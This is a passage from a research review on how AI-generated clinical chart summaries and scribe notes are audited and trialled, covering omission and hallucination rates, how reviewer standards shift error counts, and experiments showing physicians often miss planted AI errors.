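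Older audits without a current equivalent had similar findings on omissions. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, tested Llama 2, a small model by today's standards, on notes for handing patients over from the emergency department to a ward. Three physicians rated the safety of 50 AI notes on a scale from 1 (life-threatening risk) to 5 (no risk). In 13 of their 150 ratings, they gave an AI note a 2 because it was incomplete, which they never did for a physician's note. They rated no hallucination below 4. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, audited GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of GPT-4's summaries, 47% had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

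Omissions have continued with later models. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used software to search for possible omissions in 25 hospital course summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. Two physicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions from each summary and agreed that at least one was clinically meaningful in 24 of the 25.

### Audits without a human comparison

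Other researchers have examined AI text on its own. The best known of these studies is the San Diego test of Epic's chart summary, and people often cite its figures as evidence that omissions are the main problem. The ten physicians commented on 147 summaries. Kahl and colleagues counted 46 comments about missing information, five about hallucinations or other wrong statements, and 71 positive comments.

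These figures come from physicians' comments on what they happened to notice. They are not error rates, because nobody compared every summary with the whole record. The physicians could spot a missing fact only if they knew the patient or had read the notes, so the true number of omissions may well be higher. They could also use a button to rate a summary good or bad, and rated 133 of 208 as good. Some of those 133 had important criticisms in the comments, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the ratings.

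To measure actual error rates, researchers have to check the text sentence by sentence. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) did this with notes that a language model wrote from transcripts of doctors' consultations. They were testing the work of an ambient scribe, not chart summaries. Fifty doctors checked 450 notes. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and relevant content missing from the notes for 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

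The two percentages are hard to compare because one is a share of the notes and the other a share of the transcripts. The 450 notes averaged about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations each, or nine omissions for every hallucination. The doctors also marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They considered 44% of the hallucinations major, but only 17% of the omissions. A given hallucination was therefore more likely to be major, but major omissions were still about three and a half times as common as major hallucinations.

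Asgari and colleagues also found that changing the instructions alone could considerably change how often the model left things out or made them up. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each. In one, the prompt told the model that every decision was a matter of life or death and had to be completely accurate. The notes had 24 major omissions. A later prompt replaced this warning with detailed headings and told the model to record drug allergies and note which important symptoms the patient did not have. Major omissions fell to 10 and minor ones from 114 to 74. The model did worse when it first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. It made 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations, compared with four hallucinations under the life-or-death prompt.

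The most recent large audit also concerns ambient scribes, not chart summaries. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026 and collected 565 notes. They did the study at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They did not use their own products in the study. The consultations were recordings with actors, simulated visits and scripts that the researchers wrote, so no real patients took part.

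AI models did most of the counting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compared each note with its transcript twelve times, looking for a different kind of error in each of the first eleven passes and for any other errors in the last. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each of those, and a third model settled their disagreements. Only 618 findings remained, and many were duplicates, so Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. These appeared in 177 (31.3%) of the notes.

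The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. One note gave half the paracetamol dose the doctor had prescribed, and another replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed this might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the three products also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

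Some errors might not occur in a real clinic, because the scribes had no patient records and often invented a name, sex or date that a clinic's software could have supplied. Without these errors, the rate falls to 24.8%. The audit also had no human comparison, so it can't show whether doctors would have written better notes. Fox and colleagues cite a company's study of its own scribe, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the notes physicians had written for the same visits.

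### How the counting standard changes the rate

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their 31.3% figure depended on their method. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again with a different instruction. The original instruction was to reject an error if there was any defensible reason to. The new one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even if minor. The notes, transcripts and model stayed the same.

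| Reviewer and instruction | Errors upheld, of 1,295 | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreaker, strict | 134 | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards the possible errors | 1,023 | 96.5% |

The share of faulty notes thus ranges from 28% to 97% for the same set of notes. A company selling a scribe or a checking tool could accurately quote whichever figure helps its sales.

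Doctors may be closer to the second standard. Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians to judge samples of the findings, and mixed in 13 errors that the strict panel had rejected. The clinicians accepted all 13 as genuine. But they rejected only one of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with any error pointed out to them. Clinicians may report far fewer errors when they have to find them themselves. In another company's study that Fox and colleagues cite, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, and clinicians working without help found them in 6.2% of the same notes.

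The standard also affects which kinds of error seem most common. In earlier audits of scribes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. In this one they made up only 23%, although the model had searched for omissions more than for any other specific type. The strict panel upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but just 6.1% of the proposed omissions. A model can check a dose against the transcript, but to call something an omission it has to decide that the fact belonged in the note. A reviewer told to reject anything arguable will therefore reject most omissions. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), found that AI reviewers may be poor at judging omissions in any case.

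Auditors disagree about whether a fact is omitted if it appears in the wrong section of a note. The panel did not count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note, which explained 10 of 40 rejected omissions that the researchers re-examined. Other auditors count a fact as missing if it is not in the right section. Physicians who check only the "Allergies" section before prescribing a drug would probably prefer the stricter rule, because they could miss an allergy recorded elsewhere.

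For these reasons, error rates from different audits are hard to compare. Comparisons between AI and human authors are less affected by this problem. The UCSF reviewers may have been strict or lenient, but they applied the same standard to both texts without knowing who had written them, so their finding that the AI omitted about twice as much depends much less on how strict they were.

### Who decides what is important

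To count omissions, auditors have to decide which information is relevant, and experts often disagree. When two physicians in the study by Lin and colleagues reviewed 250 possible omissions, at least one of them considered 141 clinically meaningful, but they agreed on only 71 of these. The summaries therefore averaged 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions each if one physician's opinion is enough, and 2.8 if both have to agree. Neither physician had treated the patients, and both had the full notes and a short explanation of each item, so the disagreement was not simply due to one having less information.

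Relevance also depends on the reader. The missing transplant assessment in San Diego matters to a doctor about to prescribe a drug that harms the kidneys, but hardly to one stitching a cut. Another summary there left out a woman's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe premenstrual condition, although doctors had changed her medication because of it. The physician who noticed this wondered whether the model was biased against mentioning women's symptoms. One case isn't enough to tell, but if a model did consistently leave out some patients' complaints, an auditor who also thought them unimportant wouldn't notice.

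AI tools seem especially likely to leave out certain kinds of information. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, which studied scribes rather than chart summaries, found that the tools most often omitted patients' social and psychological circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients had reported. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* compared AI and human summaries of conversations with patients and found the AI summaries weaker on personal and emotional matters and on what the patients valued. An auditor who counts only diagnoses, drugs and test results would miss such omissions, even though knowing that a patient lives alone and can't climb stairs may decide whether she can go home.

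It is also debatable whether a summary meant to be short should lose marks for what it leaves out. A summary that contained everything relevant to every reader would be nearly as long as the record. If auditors penalise every omission, developers can improve their scores by making summaries longer. The British raters already found the AI's summaries padded.

A made-up example shows why this could backfire. Suppose a long summary contains 95% of the important details, but a hurried reader notices only 80% of those. The reader picks up 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the important details. If a shorter summary contains 85% of them and the reader notices 95% of those, the reader picks up 0.85 × 0.95 = 81%. An audit would rank the long summary first, because it measures only *c*, the share of important details the summary contains, and not *r*, the share of those the reader notices.

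Still, auditors can't excuse every gap. Asgari and colleagues' test, whether the missing fact could change the diagnosis or treatment, is a reasonable compromise. Under this test, a summary can leave out bunions but not a drug reaction. Auditors still need to know what the reader is about to decide, so the same chart summary needs separate audits for an emergency physician and a family doctor.

### From errors in the text to errors by the reader

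Unlike doctors at work, auditors read a summary with the notes open beside it, looking for faults, and with no patient waiting. Their harm scores estimate what could happen if a doctor relied on the text. The scores don't show whether a doctor would rely on it. Fox and colleagues state that they did not measure how many of the errors a clinician would catch before signing the note.

The NYU study comes closest, because its editors worked under time pressure and some errors remained when they finished. But the editors were improving a document, not using it to treat patients, and they had just spent ten minutes with the record, which a physician who opens a chart summary might not do.

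An audit can also make a summary look more dangerous than it is. An auditor marks a missing drug reaction as a major omission even if the pharmacist would catch it or the physician would have missed it in the full record. A summary that passes its audit can also be less safe than it looks, if the physician reads "severe aortic stenosis" in the ninth line and forgets it before reaching the bedside.

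## Trials that compare AI summaries with reading the record

Researchers can test what readers miss by giving some clinicians an AI tool and others only the record, then setting them all the same task and scoring the results. This measures the outcome directly, so researchers don't have to guess how carefully people read. Few such trials exist, and the most thorough so far had 20 participants.

### The Scout trial at Duke

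In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool they had built at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Scout, which runs on OpenAI's GPT models, answers a user's typed request by searching the patient's notes, test results and vital signs, and links each statement in its answer to the source in the record. It combines record search with chart summary, because users can ask a specific question or request a summary of the whole chart.

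Seven senior physicians from different specialties each designed a task from their own field and chose ten patients whose records they knew. Each task was a form to fill in from the record. The kidney specialist's form covered changes in kidney function, blood pressure, medication and symptoms since the last visit. The transplant form included the cause of the kidney disease, the date of the latest heart scan and a short summary of the social worker's notes. The 20 participants routinely did similar work but did not know these patients. Ten were physicians, three of them still in training, and the rest were nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other staff such as transplant coordinators.

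Each participant filled in the forms for five patients with Scout and for five others with the ordinary record alone, starting with a randomly assigned tool. This crossover design compares people with themselves, so a few unusually fast readers can't distort the result. Participants timed themselves with a stopwatch, stopping it when they would have been happy to hand the form over for further action. The physician who had designed the task then scored the forms from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, without knowing who had filled them in or which tool they had used.

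| Measure | Record alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per patient | 9.67 | 6.03 |
| Overall task load (0–100) | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Effort | 41.6 | 23.6 |
| Mental demand | 37.6 | 21.0 |
| Time pressure | 33.4 | 22.4 |
| Frustration | 31.3 | 28.0 |
| Own performance (higher is worse) | 20.1 | 24.9 |

Participants were 37.6% faster with Scout, including the time they spent typing requests and waiting for answers. Their overall task load, which excluded physical demand, fell by almost nine points. Only the difference in frustration was small enough to be chance. The forms scored 0.84 points higher for completeness with Scout, 0.20 higher for accuracy and 0.05 higher for relevance.

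### How the trial tested for lost quality

Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether the faster forms were at least as good as the slower ones. An ordinary test for a difference can't establish this, because a small trial can easily miss a real loss of quality. A result of "no significant difference" may only mean that there were too few participants.

They therefore used a non-inferiority test, in which researchers decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate. After the trial, they calculate the 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true average difference probably lies. They call the new method non-inferior only if the entire range is better than the tolerated loss.

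Gao and colleagues set the limit at a loss of half a point, and a measure passed only if its whole range was above that limit. Accuracy passed, with a range from −0.20 to 0.61, as did relevance, with a range from −0.33 to 0.43. For completeness, the whole range was above zero, from 0.44 to 1.24, which suggests that Scout made the forms more complete, although the researchers had not planned to test for an improvement.

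The half point is half the distance between adjacent whole numbers on the scoring scale, each of which is described in words. A form that scores 8 for completeness lacks only one or two secondary items, while a form that scores 7 lacks something moderately important. The physicians who did the scoring agreed that a loss of less than half a point would not be noticeable in practice. The gain of 0.84 is nearly the difference between a 7 and an 8.

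However, this limit applies to the average. Suppose a tool lowered the completeness scores of five forms in 100 from 9 to 4 and left the other 95 unchanged. A score of 4 means that a form adequately covers fewer than half of the required items, yet the average would fall by only 0.25 points. Nothing in the Duke results suggests that this happened, but a non-inferiority test on averages could miss it, just as the rising total in the invented calculation hid the loss of unusual details.

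### Why participants trusted their own work less

Participants thought they had performed slightly worse with Scout, although the physicians who scored the forms rated those completed with Scout at least as good. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who collect facts themselves become familiar with the record and so feel surer of the result. With Scout, participants had to trust a system whose reasoning they could not see, after a training video and a 30-minute meeting. The researchers think the work of checking may also explain why frustration hardly changed.

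The participants' doubt was reasonable, because they could not tell what Scout's answers lacked. Their doubt is also a good sign, since complacent users would probably have rated themselves higher. But each participant used Scout for only five patients, so the trial can't show how carefully people would check its answers after a year, when complacency is more likely.

Gao and colleagues also tested an LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's text. GPT-4.1 split 70 of Scout's answers into claims, compared each with the record, and flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies. The researchers then checked all 187 claims in five of the answers by hand. The judge had accepted 170 claims, all of them correctly, and rejected 17. Of those 17, the record supported 11, and two others were true but lacked a proper citation. The remaining four, about 2% of the 187 claims, were wrong.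 Some of Scout's errors came from outdated information that a later note contradicted.

In this small sample, the judge caught every unsupported claim but raised about twice as many false alarms, so its count of 51 errors is probably too high. The count also doesn't show what Scout omitted, because the judge started from what Scout had written.

### What the Duke trial leaves open

The biggest limitation is that the forms listed what participants should look for, and Scout can write its answer to a template that the user supplies. Our emergency physician has no such list, and the danger for the breathless woman is a fact that nobody thinks to ask about. A form prompts people to look for many such facts. The kidney form, for instance, had a line for medication side effects, so a participant would have looked for a drug reaction even if nothing else in the record drew attention to it. The better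 completeness scores show that people with Scout found more of the listed information, but not whether they would also notice something unexpected.

In a pilot outside the trial, more than 200 Duke staff sent Scout 6,641 requests in about three months. Of these, 54% were for broad summaries, histories and similar chart review. Many of those users probably had no list of required items to check the answers against.

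The researchers asked participants to verify Scout's answers, either through the links or in the record itself, which may also have made them more careful than they would be at work. The single stopwatch time doesn't separate checking from the rest of the task. Busy clinicians who skipped the checking would save more than 3.6 minutes per patient but might hand in worse forms.

The physician who designed each task was its only judge. These physicians knew the patients' records, so they could recognise a missing fact better than the outside raters in Groningen, who had no records. But each form reflects one physician's opinion of what matters, and the two physicians who reviewed omissions for *OmitEHR* often disagreed about that. The researchers removed names and made the layout uniform, but the wording may still have shown which forms came from Scout, as it did for most of the AI summaries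 in the British general practice study.

Five of the seven specialties had only two participants each, so the results are weak evidence about any one of them. The transplant staff, none of them physicians, completed 60 of the 200 cases. The four emergency medicine participants reviewed completed visits to find a more specific diagnosis than "chest pain", with no new patient waiting. The trial took place at a single health system, and the people who ran it had built the tool. Gao and colleagues write that researchers still need to analyse errors of omission.

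### Pilots with a smaller benefit

Two studies from Boston found less benefit than the Duke trial. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) built summaries for patients entering hospital with heart failure. They first listed what a doctor needs to know about these patients, including earlier heart procedures, valve disease and weight without excess fluid. A language model extracted the information on each item from recent discharge summaries and the notes of family doctors and cardiologists, then condensed it into a summary with references to the notes.

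Eight physicians each answered 19 questions about the heart failure history of the same eight patients, sometimes with only the record and sometimes with an AI summary as well. They averaged 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Practice made a bigger difference, cutting the average from 12.50 minutes on their first patient to 8.57 on their last.

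Physicians who relied on the summary for more of the questions finished faster. That doesn't prove that the summary saved them time, because they chose how much to use it. They may have relied on it most when it contained clear answers, which would also have made the questions quicker to answer.

The paper's abstract reports 88.0% correct answers with summaries and 86.4% without, but this compares questions on which physicians chose to use the summary with those on which they used only the record. When Verma and colleagues compared all the answers by whether the physician had been offered a summary, accuracy was slightly lower with a summary (86.7%) than without (88.1%). Neither difference was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread puts the true effect of having a summary between a loss of about 5.5 percentage points and a gain of about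 3. With 19 questions per patient, one answer is about 5 points, so the results are compatible with physicians getting one more answer wrong per patient when they had a summary. Unlike the Duke trial, the pilot had no preset limit for an acceptable loss.

Physicians relied on the summary alone for 83% of the questions about valve disease, but only 28% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, the group of drugs that includes lisinopril. They may have been wary of a dangerous mistake with these drugs, or the summaries may have lacked the answers. In the invented lisinopril example, a physician would have found the warning only by going back to the record.

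The second Boston study took place in a working clinic. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, Park, Sather and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to summarise scanned records from other hospitals for 62 new patients in September 2025. The physician assistants who rated the summaries normally read these scans and write a history for the surgeon, so they knew what a good summary should contain.

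They gave 84% of the summaries a high score for accuracy but gave 45% a low score for thoroughness. They reported errors in 25 summaries (40%), and the researchers judged that errors in 13 of these could affect treatment. One summary placed the cancer in the wrong breast. Another did not mention the movement of a biopsy clip, a tiny marker that shows surgeons where the tissue sample came from. Most errors in imaging results were omissions.

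In an earlier test on 50 patients, all of whom had had a mammogram, the AI's account of the mammogram was complete for 92%. Its account of magnetic resonance scans was complete for 44% of the 18 patients who had had one. This fits the concern that AI summaries cover routine details better than less common ones, although magnetic resonance scans also produce longer and more complicated reports. Park and colleagues changed the tool before the clinic pilot, but missing scan findings were still among the serious errors in the pilot.

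Park and colleagues found no clear change in mental demand or time pressure. Their evidence is weak because they compared a survey of 15 staff before the pilot with one of eight staff afterwards, with no control group. The comments are more informative. One user wrote that preparing a chart took "about the same amount of time, maybe slightly less". Others described correcting mistakes, changing the format to suit a particular surgeon and proofreading, which they had not needed to do when they wrote the history themselves. In this clinic, checking and correcting the AI's output seems to have used up most of the time it saved.

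A randomised trial in Kyoto suggests that whether AI saves time also depends on how long the work takes without it. The trial tested drafting documents, not reading charts. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) had 17 eye doctors either edit AI drafts or write from the record, using six simulated patients. Editing saved about a minute on discharge summaries, which took roughly seven minutes to write without AI, but added almost a minute to referrals, which took about three. Both differences could be due to chance. The edited documents were better than those written without AI in most respects, and the unedited AI drafts were the worst, so checking the drafts was worthwhile even when it saved no time.

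A summary can also change where people look. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), health professionals reviewed, with and without an AI summary, data that heart patients had collected. Their task load was slightly lower with the summary. Many read it first and then went to particular graphs to confirm the details. One said that after reading the summary "my eyes would be more focused on confirming it". Checking the summary this way is a sensible way to catch a false statement, but it directs attention to the graphs the summary mentions and away from any it left out.

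### Summaries and displays made without AI

Researchers have also tested whether selecting information without a language model helps clinicians. Some early tests were in intensive-care units. AWARE, a display that shows trends in a patient's data by body system, cut the time staff spent gathering data before ward rounds from 12 to 9 minutes per patient, according to *Integration of an Intensive Care Unit Visualization Dashboard (i-Dashboard)*. A newer display described in the same paper saved about 60 mouse clicks per patient and nearly six minutes compared with the ordinary record.

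The evidence for such displays is still limited. Of the four earlier randomised trials that the i-Dashboard researchers found, only the AWARE trial had shown a significant improvement over the existing record. A larger test of AWARE is under way at four American medical centres. *Investigating Information Visualization to Combat Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* (Khairat, 2025) describes a plan for 120 intensive-care clinicians to use both AWARE and their own hospital's record while a camera tracks their eyes for signs of fatigue. The clinicians also answer questions about each patient, so the trial could show whether a less tiring display helps them find the right information. Data collection was nearly complete when the plan was published in September 2025.

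The best evidence on summaries of long records comes from Norway. In *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes*, Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 93 physicians, 90 of whom contributed data, into three groups. The physicians wrote a case summary and a care plan for each of the same three real patients, whose records were 997, 1,863 and 3,050 pages long. The first group could read notes from only one provider, such as the patient's family doctor. The second could read notes from family doctors, hospitals and local care services. The third had those notes plus DigiTeam, a tool with summaries and timelines that link to the notes.

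A geriatrician and two family doctors wrote ideal answers, which the researchers split into separate statements. Physicians got a point for each statement they included, up to 67 points, according to *Dignity Care*, a presentation of the early results by Berntsen, Steinsbekk and colleagues (2025). The score is therefore close to a direct measure of recall.

Access to more notes raised the score by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. Adding DigiTeam to the same notes raised it by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 9.8), about a tenth of the scale. The physicians evidently had enough notes but, like the trainees in Oregon, missed things in them. A good selection helped them find more.

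However, AI did not write these summaries. *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026) explains that a physician on the research team prepared most of them by hand before the trial. The result shows how a careful summary can help its readers, and an AI summary would have to be about as complete to help as much. The comparison also favoured DigiTeam because some of its information about what mattered to the patients came from interviews with them, and the physicians had to cover that subject in their answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from facts that the other groups could not have found in the notes.

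DigiTeam did not save time, although the researchers had expected it to, as they wrote in *Improving Comprehensive Care with better information overview* (2026), an abstract from before the results were in. Emén and colleagues' computer logs show that physicians with DigiTeam spent an average of 24 minutes on each patient and opened 8.3 of the original notes. They used the summaries alongside the notes, which apparently helped them give better answers rather than finish sooner. But they worked in a quiet session with no time limit, and a hurried emergency physician might read only the summary.

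### Trials in working clinics

Apart from the breast surgery pilot, these tests of AI took place outside everyday patient care. Two larger American trials test chart summaries in ordinary outpatient work. *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, from the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a plan to randomise 284 physicians and other outpatient clinicians to either Epic's chart summary or their usual practice for 90 days. The trial began in February 2026 and was due to finish in May. No results appear to have come out by early December.

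The trial's main outcome is how demanding clinicians find it to read the record before a visit. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial registrations, clinicians rate mental demand, time pressure, physical demand and effort from 0 to 100 each, and the researchers add up the four ratings. The total leaves out how clinicians rate their own performance, the one scale on which Scout's users did worse, though a separate question covers how effectively they think they prepare for visits. The same team's earlier scribe trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, also used a four-item task load score.

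Clinicians in the UCLA trial were free to ignore the summary, so the result will show the effect of offering the tool, which may be smaller than the effect of using it. The tool could summarise at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters, roughly 4,000 words. For a patient with a record as long as the Wisconsin median, the AI would receive less than a tenth of the text.

UCLA also plans to measure time spent in the record, job satisfaction, productivity and patients' experience of their care. None of these measures would directly show whether a clinician missed a drug reaction.

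According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden*, the University of North Carolina plans to enrol 150 outpatient specialists in a similar trial of a summary tool called Evidently, giving half of them the tool immediately and the other half after eight weeks. This trial also relies largely on clinicians' own reports of their workload. Participants in both trials know whether they have the new tool, and those who expect it to help may report a lower workload for that reason alone. Computer logs of their reading time would be less open to this bias.

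NYU Langone plans a randomised trial of its tool for drafting hospital course summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The trial would measure the quality of clinicians' notes and how long they take to write. Since NYU counts completeness as part of quality, the trial could detect omissions that remain after a doctor edits the draft.

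## Experiments with errors planted in AI text

Researchers can measure how often people catch an error in AI text by planting the same one for every participant and counting how many correct it. Audits count the errors in AI text but don't show whether a busy professional would notice them. The trials at Duke and in Boston came closer by scoring finished work, but their participants saw whatever errors the tool happened to make, so the scores don't show how many people caught any particular one.

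Researchers still need audits to learn how often a tool makes such errors at work. Harm depends on both that rate and how often readers miss the errors. If one summary in 100 contains a dangerous error and readers miss it two-thirds of the time, about one summary in 150 will mislead its reader.

### Faulty replies to patients

The best-known experiment of this kind tested draft replies to patients, not chart summaries. US primary care physicians get almost 50 electronic messages from patients a day, according to Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reported that more than 100 health systems already use AI to help with these inboxes.

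Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician saw 18 patient messages with an AI draft for each, edited the drafts where necessary and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors:

- One misspelled the name of a drug.
- One gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One understated the urgency of symptoms that could mean a blood clot.
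- One concerned a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The child needed urgent treatment, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses.

According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each faulty draft without edits. At least four others therefore edited each draft but left the error in, so a hospital that took edits as a sign of careful checking would have been misled.

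These rates are rough because the group was small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, and even 43% would be worrying when the error concerns a possible blood clot.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that, in a survey after the experiment, 80% of the physicians agreed that the drafts had reduced their cognitive workload and 95% that they were helpful. In the same survey, 70% considered the drafts accurate and 75% considered them safe to use, although 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one error to a fictitious patient. The workload figure is fairly weak evidence, because the physicians did not write any replies without AI during the experiment and could only compare the drafts with their memory of ordinary work.

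Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations for the missed errors. One is automation complacency. Because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, the physicians may have become less careful. Another is functional fixedness, where having a plausible answer makes it harder to think of alternatives. A physician who has just read "stomach virus" may find it harder to think of ketoacidosis. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other.

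The experiment also had no group that answered the same messages without AI. Some physicians might have thought of a stomach virus or remembered the old vaccination advice on their own. The experiment therefore shows that physicians let many errors through, but not that the AI drafts made them send more errors than they would have without AI.

### Missing warnings compared with wrong statements

Two of the four drafts contained wrong statements (the drug name and the vaccination advice), and the other two lacked a proper warning. Five physicians dealt with the possible ketoacidosis, and five to seven corrected each of the other errors, so any difference is at most two people and could easily be chance. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also interprets the experiment as showing that physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

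This is some evidence against the idea that omissions are especially hard to notice. But these omissions were unusually easy to spot, because the warning signs were in a short patient message that the physician had to read anyway, and the drafts left out a conclusion that any doctor is trained to draw. By contrast, a drug reaction missing from a chart summary may be in a note that the physician never opens.

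Biro and Ratwani nevertheless write that missing content can be harder to spot than incorrect content, though they are discussing a different experiment, on ambient scribes rather than chart summaries. Two physicians read out scripted consultations with researchers playing the patients, while two commercial scribes took notes. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, none of them planted. Omissions were the most common type, and the physicians took almost four and a half minutes to correct each note. A false statement is visible in the note, but to notice a missing fact a doctor has to remember the conversation, which the reader of a chart summary usually can't do because there was no conversation.

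Clinicians can find many omissions if they look for them. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a system that flags likely errors in AI-written medical summaries. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians working without the flags found 50.4% of the omissions, which again were real, not planted.

In the invented calculation, the reader had to recover 45% of the unusual details missing from the summary to do as well as before. A clinician who checked every summary as thoroughly as these reviewers did would recover more than that. However, the reviewers had the source beside the summary, and their job was to check it. The breathless woman's record has 359 notes, whereas even the longest type of source document in Bedi and colleagues' project averaged only 359 sentences.

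### Wrong advice for physicians trained in AI

If people miss errors because they don't know that AI makes them, training should help. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a trial that recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically.

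Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from written descriptions and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference works. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients. The other half received the recommendations unaltered. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final choice and the next steps they proposed. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

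Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given flawed recommendations also chose the right diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

These averages include the three patients for whom both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors did not affect the scores for those patients, the whole loss came from the other three, at an average of about 28 points each. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

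As Sánchez points out, every participant in the trial had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done. The trial therefore doesn't show that training is useless. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a prompt at the moment of decision could reduce automation bias.

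Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show how physicians would have scored without it. If they would have scored 74%, the sound advice raised scores by about 11 points and the flawed advice did almost no harm. If they would have scored 84%, the sound advice hardly helped and the flawed advice lowered scores by about 11 points. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool would need to know which is true.

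### When a citation supports the wrong answer

Many summary tools link their statements to sources so that readers can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what physicians do with such sources. Their tool, CORA, answers questions about skin disease and shows the passages from guidelines and a textbook that it based the answer on.

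The 46 participants, all physicians in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer and then saw CORA's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. CORA got about one question in eight wrong without the researchers planting any errors, and the invitation did not mention that it would make mistakes.

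Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. For the question of missed errors, the most important cases are the 48 in which a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong:

| Physician's view of CORA's sources | Cases | Physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source supports the answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
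| At least one source supports the answer | 23 | 8 (35%) |

Sources also helped physicians who were wrong at first. When CORA was right, these physicians adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a source supported it, compared with 34% if they thought none did. They were therefore using the sources as intended, to decide whether to accept CORA's answer, but a passage could be about the right disease or drug without proving the answer.

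Forty-eight cases is a small sample, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so the table can't show that the citation itself changed anyone's mind. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their answer. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question.

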